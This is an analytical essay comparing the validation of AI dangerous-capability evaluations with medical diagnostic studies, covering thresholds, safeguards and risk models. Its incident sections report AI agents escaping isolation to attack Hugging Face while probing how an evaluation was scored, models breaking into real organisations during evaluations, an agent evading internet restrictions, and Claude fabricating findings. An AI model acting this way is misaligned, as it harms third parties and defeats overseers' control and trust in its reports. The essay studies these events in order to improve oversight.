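This matters when a study uses follow-up for only some patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Of these, 57 had an X-ray of the blood vessels and the other 74 had only follow-up. A small, harmless clot could count as a missed case in the first group and as no clot in the second.

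A dangerous capability that nobody exploits resembles a clot that dissolves, and follow-up would record the AI model as harmless.

AI models also have no natural follow-up period. Someone planning a biological attack might need years, while developers release new models every few months, so the attacker might have used several. New software built around an old model can make it more capable than it was when tested, much as a patient can develop a new clot after being tested. And once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot track what people do with their copies.

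### Treatment hides correct warnings

Doctors treat pulmonary embolism with anticoagulants, drugs that hinder clotting. *Clinical trials that have influenced the treatment of venous thromboembolism* credits Barritt and Jordan with the first randomised trial to show that the drugs work, in 1960. Because the drugs work, following up treated patients is a poor way to check whether their positive test results were correct.

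Suppose a test flags 100 patients, all of whom have clots. Without treatment, 30 of them would have another clot within three months, but anticoagulants prevent 27 of those. A researcher who judged the test by later clots would find three and count the other 97 patients as false alarms, although all 100 had clots when they were tested.

That is why researchers check positive results with a scan and use follow-up only for negative ones. Even among the negatives, treatment can distort the results. *The diagnostic performance of the YEARS and Pulmonary Embolism Graduated D-dimer algorithms* studied people with previous clots, many of whom were already taking anticoagulants. Doctors ruled out a new clot in 125 patients, but three of them developed one within three months, all three while taking anticoagulants. In such a group, the failure rate may be low because of the drugs rather than the accuracy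 of the test. *Ruling out Pulmonary Embolism in Patients with (Suspected) COVID-19* therefore counted failures only among patients whose doctors had withheld anticoagulants.

The same difficulty affects formulas that predict a patient's risk years ahead. In a hypothetical example from *Treatment use in prognostic model research*, doctors use a predicted five-year risk of heart and circulatory disease to decide who should take statins. Patients with a high predicted risk take the drugs, which lowers their risk. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* explains that a sound formula then appears to overestimate risk.

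*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) concludes that if a formula becomes worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients after doctors start using it, that may be a sign that it is helping. Conversely, a harmful formula can look accurate if it wrongly predicts that certain patients are beyond help and they die because doctors withhold treatment in response.

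When a model reaches a capability threshold, its developer may train it to refuse dangerous requests, block suspicious users or limit who has access. If no attack follows, either these safeguards worked or the evaluation raised a false alarm. The outcome looks the same in both cases, and evaluators have no independent way to establish whether the warning was right.

A warning could also be self-fulfilling. If a developer announced that its new model was exceptionally good at hacking, criminals might choose that model over an equally capable rival, and the announcement would seem to have predicted the harm.

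Medical researchers can separate a test's value from the effect of treatment by testing everyone and then choosing at random whom to treat. They can see whether untreated patients who tested positive do worse than those who tested negative. The equivalent for AI would be to release some apparently dangerous models without safeguards, which would be indefensible. Statistical adjustment can't replace this experiment if developers safeguard every model they flag, because it needs some flagged models without safeguards for comparison.

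Even without a randomised experiment, waiting permits the harm it is meant to measure. Doctors use follow-up for patients they believe are at low risk, and a patient who gets worse can come back for treatment. Most victims of an AI-enabled catastrophe would never have agreed to take part, and it might be too late to help them.

### Relating results to later events

Follow-up also suits a looser kind of validation, in which researchers ask only whether test results are related to later events. Rutjes and colleagues favour this kind when there is no acceptable reference standard. For example, among people admitted to hospital with chest pain, those with higher levels of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, had more heart problems over the next 30 days, which was a good reason to use the troponin test.

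An evaluator could compare the harm that followed the release of high-scoring and low-scoring AI models. This would not require an agreed cut-off, and missing a few harmful events would not ruin the comparison. Safeguards would still distort it, and it would still be possible only if some harmful events had occurred.

### What quiet years are worth

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, two of the median forecasts for the yearly risk of a large disease outbreak were 0.3% and 0.7%. Suppose one of these is correct and three years pass without an outbreak. The probability of this is 0.997³, or 99.1%, if the risk is 0.3%, and 0.993³, or 97.9%, if it is 0.7%, so the three years favour the lower figure by a factor of only 1.012.

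The table shows how slowly the evidence builds up for someone who at first thinks the two figures equally likely.

| Years without an outbreak | Factor in favour of 0.3% | Probability that 0.3% is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.012 | 50.3% |
| 10 | 1.04 | 51.0% |
| 50 | 1.22 | 55.0% |
| 100 | 1.49 | 59.9% |
| 573 | 10 | 90.9% |

The Dutch study yielded a good deal of information in three months because it followed 603 patients at once. The AI forecasts are for the whole world in a given year, so each year provides only one observation. Counting every AI model on the market separately would not add more.

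Years without a catastrophe are evidence against very high estimates of the risk. Three such years are about eight times as likely if the yearly risk is 0.3% as if it is 50%. But three such years on their own exclude only yearly risks above 63%, by the same formula that gave the upper bounds for matching trials.

Even an outbreak would do little to decide between the 0.3% and 0.7% forecasts, because it would favour the higher one by a factor of only about 2.3. Investigators could learn much more by finding out whether an AI model had helped to cause the outbreak.

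### Cyberattacks that have happened

Computer intrusions are different because they are common and AI models have already taken part in some. Test results are also available for comparison.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a simulated attack on a computer network. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May it reported 6 of 10 for a later version. If the two versions were equally good, the later one would still lead by at least this much about 18% of the time by chance. It is therefore uncertain whether the later version is better, but both results show that the model can complete the attack.

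In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that attackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. It estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Claude had also exaggerated some of its findings and made others up, which Anthropic saw as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

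In July 2026 there was an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably done it while taking a cybersecurity evaluation, and published an incident report in August. METR investigated separately and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

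On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during evaluations that the company had set up wrongly. The earliest evaluation dated from April. According to Anadolu Agency's report of the disclosure, a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

More cases have come out since. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites during the summer. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India.

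In the Hugging Face attack and the three breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July, the harm came from the developers' own tests. A follow-up study that looked only at how the public used released models would have missed all of it.

### Did the models that scored higher do more?

These incidents give cyber evaluations confirmed cases of dangerous capability, which biology evaluations lack. When a model has broken into a real organisation, an evaluator can check whether a given test had flagged that model beforehand.

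There are few such models. The espionage campaign, the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three breaches involved about five models, if OpenAI's agents count as one. Even if a test had flagged all five in advance, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would extend down to 48%. Its specificity would remain unknown, because a model with no known incidents may be just as capable.

The way these cases arose also makes the tests look more predictive. Developers presumably run their most demanding cyber evaluations on models they already consider capable, so weaker models have fewer chances to break out of a badly configured evaluation. This is another case of partial verification. High scores would be associated with real intrusions partly because high-scoring models had more chances to commit them.

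The espionage campaign fits the pattern less well. The attackers used a 2025 model, older and presumably weaker than Mythos Preview. If a model counted as dangerous only when it could complete AISI's simulated attack, that model would probably have passed as safe, yet people did real damage with it. A test of what a model can do alone may be a poor guide to what a skilled team can do with it, a weakness that uplift studies are meant to address.

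To find out whether models that score high do more harm in general, an evaluator needs rates of harm. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with self-driving cars in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. US regulators collect reports of crashes, but a company whose cars drive further has more opportunities to crash. A study of Waymo's cars therefore calculated a crash rate over 7.14 million miles and compared it with the rate for human drivers. The comparison still depended on choosing human drivers who faced similar roads and conditions. Severe crashes are so rare that a convincing comparison takes hundreds of millions of miles.

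For AI agents, the counterpart of mileage might be hours of use, separated by what the agents were doing and which systems they could reach. Suppose one model commits 10 intrusions in a million hours and another commits 20 in ten million. The second has more intrusions but a fifth of the rate. Outsiders can't calculate these rates without records that developers hold.

In simulations, the number of runs is known, so a rate can be calculated. In September 2026, The Next Web reported AISI's results for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber filters switched off. The model completed a simulated attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. This suggests the newer model is more inclined to overstep, more able to, or both. But this is another test, not a record of real events. OpenAI has also restricted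 Astra's full cyber abilities because of the danger, so its record after release may look better than its scores suggest.

### Which incidents become known

Known incidents include only those that somebody noticed, traced to an AI model and decided to publish. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion on the 16th, but OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible until the 20th. OpenAI could work this out because it had the agents' records. If a criminal had run a downloaded model on a private computer, investigators might never have learned that AI was involved.

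The Australian researchers' rule of attributing unexplained deaths to clots would not help here. Few patients die in a three-month study, so the rule adds only a handful of doubtful cases. Unexplained intrusions are common, and most are probably ordinary crime, so a rule attributing them to AI would produce more false cases than real ones.

When harm does occur, it is hard to tell whether an AI model was responsible for it, too. Anthropic did not name the targets of the espionage campaign, so its account is hard for outsiders to confirm. Even if every detail is right, a well-funded state group might have broken into the same organisations without the model, perhaps more slowly.

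Selective reporting could even reverse a comparison between developers, because one that monitors its models closely and publishes what it finds will seem to have more dangerous models than one that does neither. Lin and colleagues point out that a system's operator usually has the best data about it and also an interest in the conclusion. They ask for open methods and, where possible, independent replication, rather than dismissing operators' studies. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a good example of outside scrutiny, but it covers only one event, which isn't enough to estimate a rate.

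### From a breach to a catastrophe

Lesser harms are evidence about a catastrophe to the extent that they involve the same steps. Jackson and colleagues take inspiration from the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the probability of catastrophic accidents at nuclear power plants. The study broke each accident into smaller failures that engineers could observe, estimated a probability for each, and combined those probabilities. Jackson and colleagues also describe statistical models that could revise such estimates as new incidents occur.

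Cyber incidents could supply some of the numbers, such as how often an agent that tries to enter a protected network succeeds. A catastrophe would require much more, for example disabling a power grid long enough to kill many people despite engineers' efforts to restore it. None of the incidents described here came close to that. Suppose an agent gets into the network in half of its attempts, and the chance that it then causes catastrophic damage is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The probability that an attempt ends in catastrophe is then between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20. However precisely researchers measure the first step, the top of that range will still be 100 times the bottom.

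The evidence is weaker still for biology. Making a pathogen, unlike a computer intrusion, requires laboratory work, where AI models have so far helped novices much less than their benchmark scores suggested. Good evidence that cyber scores predict intrusions would therefore not validate the Virology Capabilities Test.

Jackson and colleagues warn that breaking an accident down this way assumes people can list the ways a system might fail, which is difficult for general-purpose AI. Incidents may be most useful for adding to that list. Before July 2026, few evaluators would have thought to test whether hundreds of supposedly isolated agents might jointly attack another company to find out how an evaluation scored them.

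## Acting on a capability threshold without a validated test

Developers can't postpone every release until somebody has validated a dangerous-capability evaluation, so they act on thresholds instead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company's policy as a set of if-then commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made commitments of the same form. It is difficult to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, because nobody can directly test most of the capabilities that the thresholds describe.

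### How the thresholds are worded

The table paraphrases five thresholds. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries come from the companies' *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), respectively. The CB-1 entry follows *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's policy. The CB-2 entry follows *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

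| Threshold | What a model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon |
| OpenAI, High (biology) | Give people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
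| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out a novel attack given only a general goal |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) | Help attackers with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with having no generative AI |

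In a direct test of OpenAI's High threshold for biology, novices would try to make a known pathogen, half with the model and half with the tools available in 2021. Nobody could run this test ethically. The Active Site trial is the nearest substitute, but it used a harmless virus, and its control group had access to the 2025 internet.

Google DeepMind's threshold is even harder to test because it is based on expected harm, which depends on how many people attempt an attack and how well others defend against it. A perfect measurement of the model's capabilities would not be enough to show whether it had crossed the threshold.

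OpenAI tries to make up for the lack of a validated test by evaluating models in two stages. It first runs automated tests on every new frontier model, using cut-offs fixed in advance that it calls "indicative thresholds". It can then order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study, to check the results. This is partial verification, because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may clear a model that stays below the cut-offs without a deep dive, so a dangerous model that the automated tests miss may go undetected. OpenAI wants its tests to have high precision (few false alarms among the positives) and high recall (sensitivity), but it can't calculate either without knowing which models are dangerous.

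If a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds but the company judges it to be still far from the level of concern, the company may move the threshold. This is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious, but it means the company can respond to a positive result by changing what counts as one. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

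A developer can also redefine the condition it tests for. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) revised CB-2 "to better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas, the old wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic regards the new wording as a clarification. Two weeks later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, although it thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That capability seems close to what the old wording described, so the revision may have affected the verdict. When doctors narrow the definition of a disease, researchers have to measure a test's accuracy again because different patients count as having the disease.

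### Four decisions

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter protections against misuse and model theft. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model without them only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. After the uplift trials, expert probing and virology tests described earlier, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold for biological weapons, so it applied the safeguards, accepting that they might be unnecessary.

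Nobody knows whether it was one, because the Active Site trial, which included Opus 4, could easily have missed a modest effect.

Two months later, OpenAI gave a High rating for biology to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a web browser and other software by itself. Like Anthropic, OpenAI chose to risk a false alarm rather than miss a possible danger. It called the rating a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had warned in June that its models might soon reach this level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), and had begun to strengthen its safeguards.

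By December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity as well. Its models' best score on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. Preparing before a test comes back positive means that a slow or inconclusive test does less damage.

OpenAI decided about GPT-6 Astra in two stages. It announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It cited a few days of internal evaluations and expert opinion, but gave no scores. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and it monitored all use of the model as an agent. If Astra had turned out to be below the threshold, the false alarm would have delayed that work.

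By 1 September, OpenAI had much more specific evidence. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

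A working attack on a real browser is an example of the capability itself, so it is better evidence than biology evaluators usually have. Some inference is still needed, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and a power station's control software may differ a good deal from a browser. But much less is needed than when evaluators use a virology quiz to judge whether a model has the ability to help make a weapon.

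Under its own framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model rated Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient and released the model on 3 September, with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted. The main risk now is that the safeguards are weaker than OpenAI believes. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would still have to get past OpenAI's other filters and monitoring.

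Later that month, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The CB-1 finding could be a false alarm if the model is of little practical help to a novice. Anthropic could also have missed a danger in concluding that the model had not reached CB-2. That conclusion rested largely on the model's resemblance to Mythos 5.1, so an error about Mythos 5.1 would carry over to Opus 5.5.

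The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* accepts Anthropic's verdict, but estimates that human participants in an RNA design test had two to ten times the model's resources. The model might have scored higher with more computing.

Anthropic seems to have handled uncertainty differently in 2025 and 2026. It was unsure whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold, so it acted as though the model had. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* records that the company was also unsure whether Mythos 5 had reached the CB-2 threshold, but concluded that the model had not. However, gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* reports that Anthropic applied protective measures for both thresholds to Mythos 5. If so, the two decisions differed less in practice than their wording suggests.

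### Ruling out and ruling in

An easy test can rule out a danger if every route to that danger requires the skill the test measures. For example, a model that can't answer basic questions about growing viruses won't be much help to someone who wants to grow one. But the laboratory trial suggested that a model may not be much help even if it answers them all. Such a test has high sensitivity and low specificity, so only a negative result is informative. Doctors use the D-dimer test for blood clots in the same way, to decide who can skip a scan.

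Very hard tests have the opposite weakness. David Duvenaud, who helped develop evaluations at Anthropic, points out that it is easy to invent a task that would be terrifying if a model could do it. His example, in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (2024), is guessing a person's password by looking at them. A model that fails this test could still be dangerous in other ways. Astra's attack on the browser settled so much because the model passed a hard test.

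Easy tests were useful as long as models failed them. Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of the scale on many of Anthropic's tests, and *Section 2* notes that the company therefore made judgement calls in concluding that catastrophic risks remained low. The problem extends beyond biology. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out its threshold for automated AI research with confidence, and that doing so required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz supported releasing that model under ASL-3 but thought that Anthropic's process was breaking down.

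Most frontier models may soon pass every easy test and fail some of the hard ones, which wouldn't show whether they are dangerous. Evaluators can write harder tests, but a model's failure is reassuring only if an attacker would need the skill being tested. For example, a model that can't design an original experiment could still guide someone through a published one.

gentic.news argues that this gap biases verdicts towards "not crossed". If no available test can show that a model has crossed a threshold, a developer that waits for proof will always record it as below. The article favours intermediate warning levels. Google DeepMind introduced something similar in April 2026, a lower level for models that create a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm. This allows a developer to respond in proportion before it is sure about the higher level, though the lower level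 also needs a test that works.

### How probable a danger has to be

Doctors often have to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. In 1975, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how sure they need to be. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, B the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and C the net cost of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment is better on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

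p > C ÷ (C + B)

For an AI model, treatment means adding safeguards or restricting access. C is the harm from a false alarm, and B is the harm that acting would prevent. If a missed danger would do 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, and safeguards would prevent all of that harm, a developer should act when the probability of danger exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. If safeguards would prevent only half of it, the threshold rises to about 2%.

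Under this rule, "we cannot rule it out" is a sensible reason to act, because safeguards can be worthwhile even if a model is probably not dangerous. The rule also means a developer sometimes needs only a rough probability. Two people who gave Opus 4 a 5% and a 50% chance of having reached the threshold should both have applied the safeguards, if they agreed on the costs.

The decision is harder when a model tests negative. Suppose evaluators think there is a 5% probability that a model is dangerous before it gets a reassuring result on an evaluation with a specificity of 0.9. If the evaluation's sensitivity is also 0.9, the probability falls to 0.6%, and the developer need not act. If the sensitivity is 0.5, the same result lowers the probability only to 2.8%, and the developer should act.

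The table shows how sensitive the evaluation would have to be for a negative result to bring the probability below the 1/101 threshold, with specificity still at 0.9.

| Probability of danger before the test | Sensitivity needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 56% |
| 5% | 83% |
| 20% | 96% |
| 50% | 99% |

An evaluation that detected ten out of ten dangerous models might still have a sensitivity as low as 69%, which is enough only for the first row. No dangerous-capability evaluation has a record that good. The probability before the test also comes from expert opinion.

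The rule can't turn an unvalidated score into a decision. But a developer could publish the probability and costs it assumed, so that outsiders could see whether another reasonable assumption would have reversed the decision.

### What false alarms cost

At a threshold of about 1%, most alarms should be false. If a developer restricts 100 models that each have a 2% chance of being dangerous, it will restrict about 98 of them unnecessarily. The threshold is this low only because of the assumption that each false alarm does very little harm compared with a missed danger.

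Safeguards adopted because of a false alarm can lead to some of the harm they are meant to prevent. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. They may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long tasks that seem unrelated to security. If a defender can't use the model to find a flaw, an attacker may find it first. Similarly, a filter that blocks dangerous biology may also block vaccine research.

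Google DeepMind recommends fairly strong security against theft for models that reach its cyber threshold, but not the highest levels, because it thinks the harm to innovation would probably not be justified. It expects automated defences to adapt if somebody steals such a model. This kind of argument is reasonable, but it depends on a forecast about defenders that no capability test can support.

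The costs also depend on what the developer does. Suppose monitoring a model costs a thousandth of the harm it would prevent, while halting development costs a tenth. Under the rule, the developer should then monitor above a probability of about 0.1% and halt above about 9%. A developer that is unsure can therefore start with cheap measures. OpenAI partly did this when it first responded to Astra, monitoring the model's use as an agent and pausing only the work that did not meet its new requirements.

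The threshold that best serves a developer may differ from the one that best serves the public. The developer bears much of the cost of a false alarm through delays and lost sales, but most victims of a catastrophe would be other people. In an invented example, a developer that expected to bear only 5 of the 100 units of harm from a missed danger would serve its own interests by waiting to act until the probability of danger reached about 17%. This is a good reason for outsiders to review the decision. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version of the company's framework, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

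Competitors' releases also affect the calculation. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The treatment rule partly supports this, because safeguards prevent less harm if attackers can use the rival's model instead. But if several developers reason this way, each can cite another's weaker safeguards as a reason to lower its own.

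### Splitting a catastrophe into steps

Researchers can use a risk model to estimate the probabilities and harms that the treatment rule requires. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Murray and others that starts with a few representative attack scenarios. For each scenario, researchers estimate how often people would attempt the attack, how likely they would be to complete every step, and how much harm would follow. They use historical data for the risk without AI, then ask experts how a given benchmark score would change each estimate. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and combines them into a range for the expected yearly damage. Barrett and others have applied the method to cyberattacks.

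Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 groups a year attempt a biological attack. Of these, 30% obtain the materials, 5% of those complete the laboratory work, and 2% of those cause a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is 20 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.006 a year. If AI multiplies the laboratory success rate by 1.42, the central estimate from the Active Site trial's pooled analysis, the expected number rises to about 0.0085 a year.

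Nobody can check the final figure against a record of catastrophes, but researchers can check the laboratory step with an experiment, which Jackson and colleagues call partial validation. They suggest running randomised trials of particular steps and comparing the results with the risk model's estimates before adding the new data to the model. In cybersecurity, for example, researchers could measure how much better novice hackers do at a challenge when they have unrestricted access to an AI model.

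The forecasts for the Active Site trial were in effect such a check. A risk model using the median forecast for novices with AI would have overstated their success about fivefold. Finding this out was useful and did not require anyone to make a dangerous virus.

Testing one step is most informative about relative risk. If AI helped only with the laboratory work, it would multiply the total risk by 1.42, regardless of how many groups made an attempt. But if it helped just as much with obtaining materials and with causing a catastrophe afterwards, it would multiply the risk by 1.42³, or almost three. A trial of the laboratory step can't distinguish between these cases.

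It also matters whether the uncertainties are related. Suppose that an attack has four steps, and that an attacker using a certain AI model has either a 10% or a 50% chance of completing each one. Both values seem equally likely. If the four uncertainties are independent, the average chance of completing the attack is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If a model that is good at one step is good at all of them, the average is (0.1⁴ + 0.5⁴)/2, or 3.1%, which is almost four times as high.

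Jackson and colleagues consider the second case more realistic because AI capabilities tend to improve together. Yet most current risk models treat the steps as independent. Accounting for the dependence is laborious, since five parameters form ten pairs that might be related and ten parameters form 45. Jackson and colleagues therefore see a good practical case for simpler risk models.

Duvenaud's team first tried to combine levels of hacking, planning and social engineering into one threshold, which Duvenaud says became "a big mess". To try to connect test scores with thresholds, the team then measured how models behaved in single interactions, simulated a year of deployment with hundreds of thousands of those interactions, and worked backwards to an acceptable score. He thinks the new method is better, but he was still unsure whether the tests measured the hard part of a real attack, which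 might be having to wait for the right moment.

### What no trial can check

Some steps are too dangerous to test. Researchers can't release a pathogen to see whether it spreads, or disable a power grid to see how quickly engineers restore it. Trials also can't show how many people want to attempt an attack, or how attackers and defenders will respond to each other over several years. As criminals come to use AI routinely, it will also be harder to find recent data on attacks without AI, which risk models need as a baseline.

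Scenarios that nobody has thought of are a more basic problem. A risk model that covers only some routes to catastrophe will probably understate the total risk, and participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues thought that many current methods give only a lower bound. If the estimate is already too high, the developer has a reason to act even though the list of scenarios is incomplete. But a low estimate is not enough to clear a model, because the missing scenarios could still raise the risk above the threshold.

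Researchers can check how stable a risk model's estimate is by changing each assumption in turn. If the estimated risk hardly changes when the number of attackers varies tenfold, an error in that number matters little. If changing an assumption moves the estimate from well below the action threshold to well above it, the developer knows to investigate that assumption first. But a stable estimate can still be wrong, for example because every version of the risk model leaves out the same route to harm.

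Workshop participants also expected researchers to need several risk models with different assumptions. Two risk models might give very different estimates of the expected yearly damage but both predict that screening DNA orders would prevent more of it than adding another filter to a chatbot. That could be enough to decide which safeguard to add first, even though neither estimate could show that an AI model was safe to release without safeguards.
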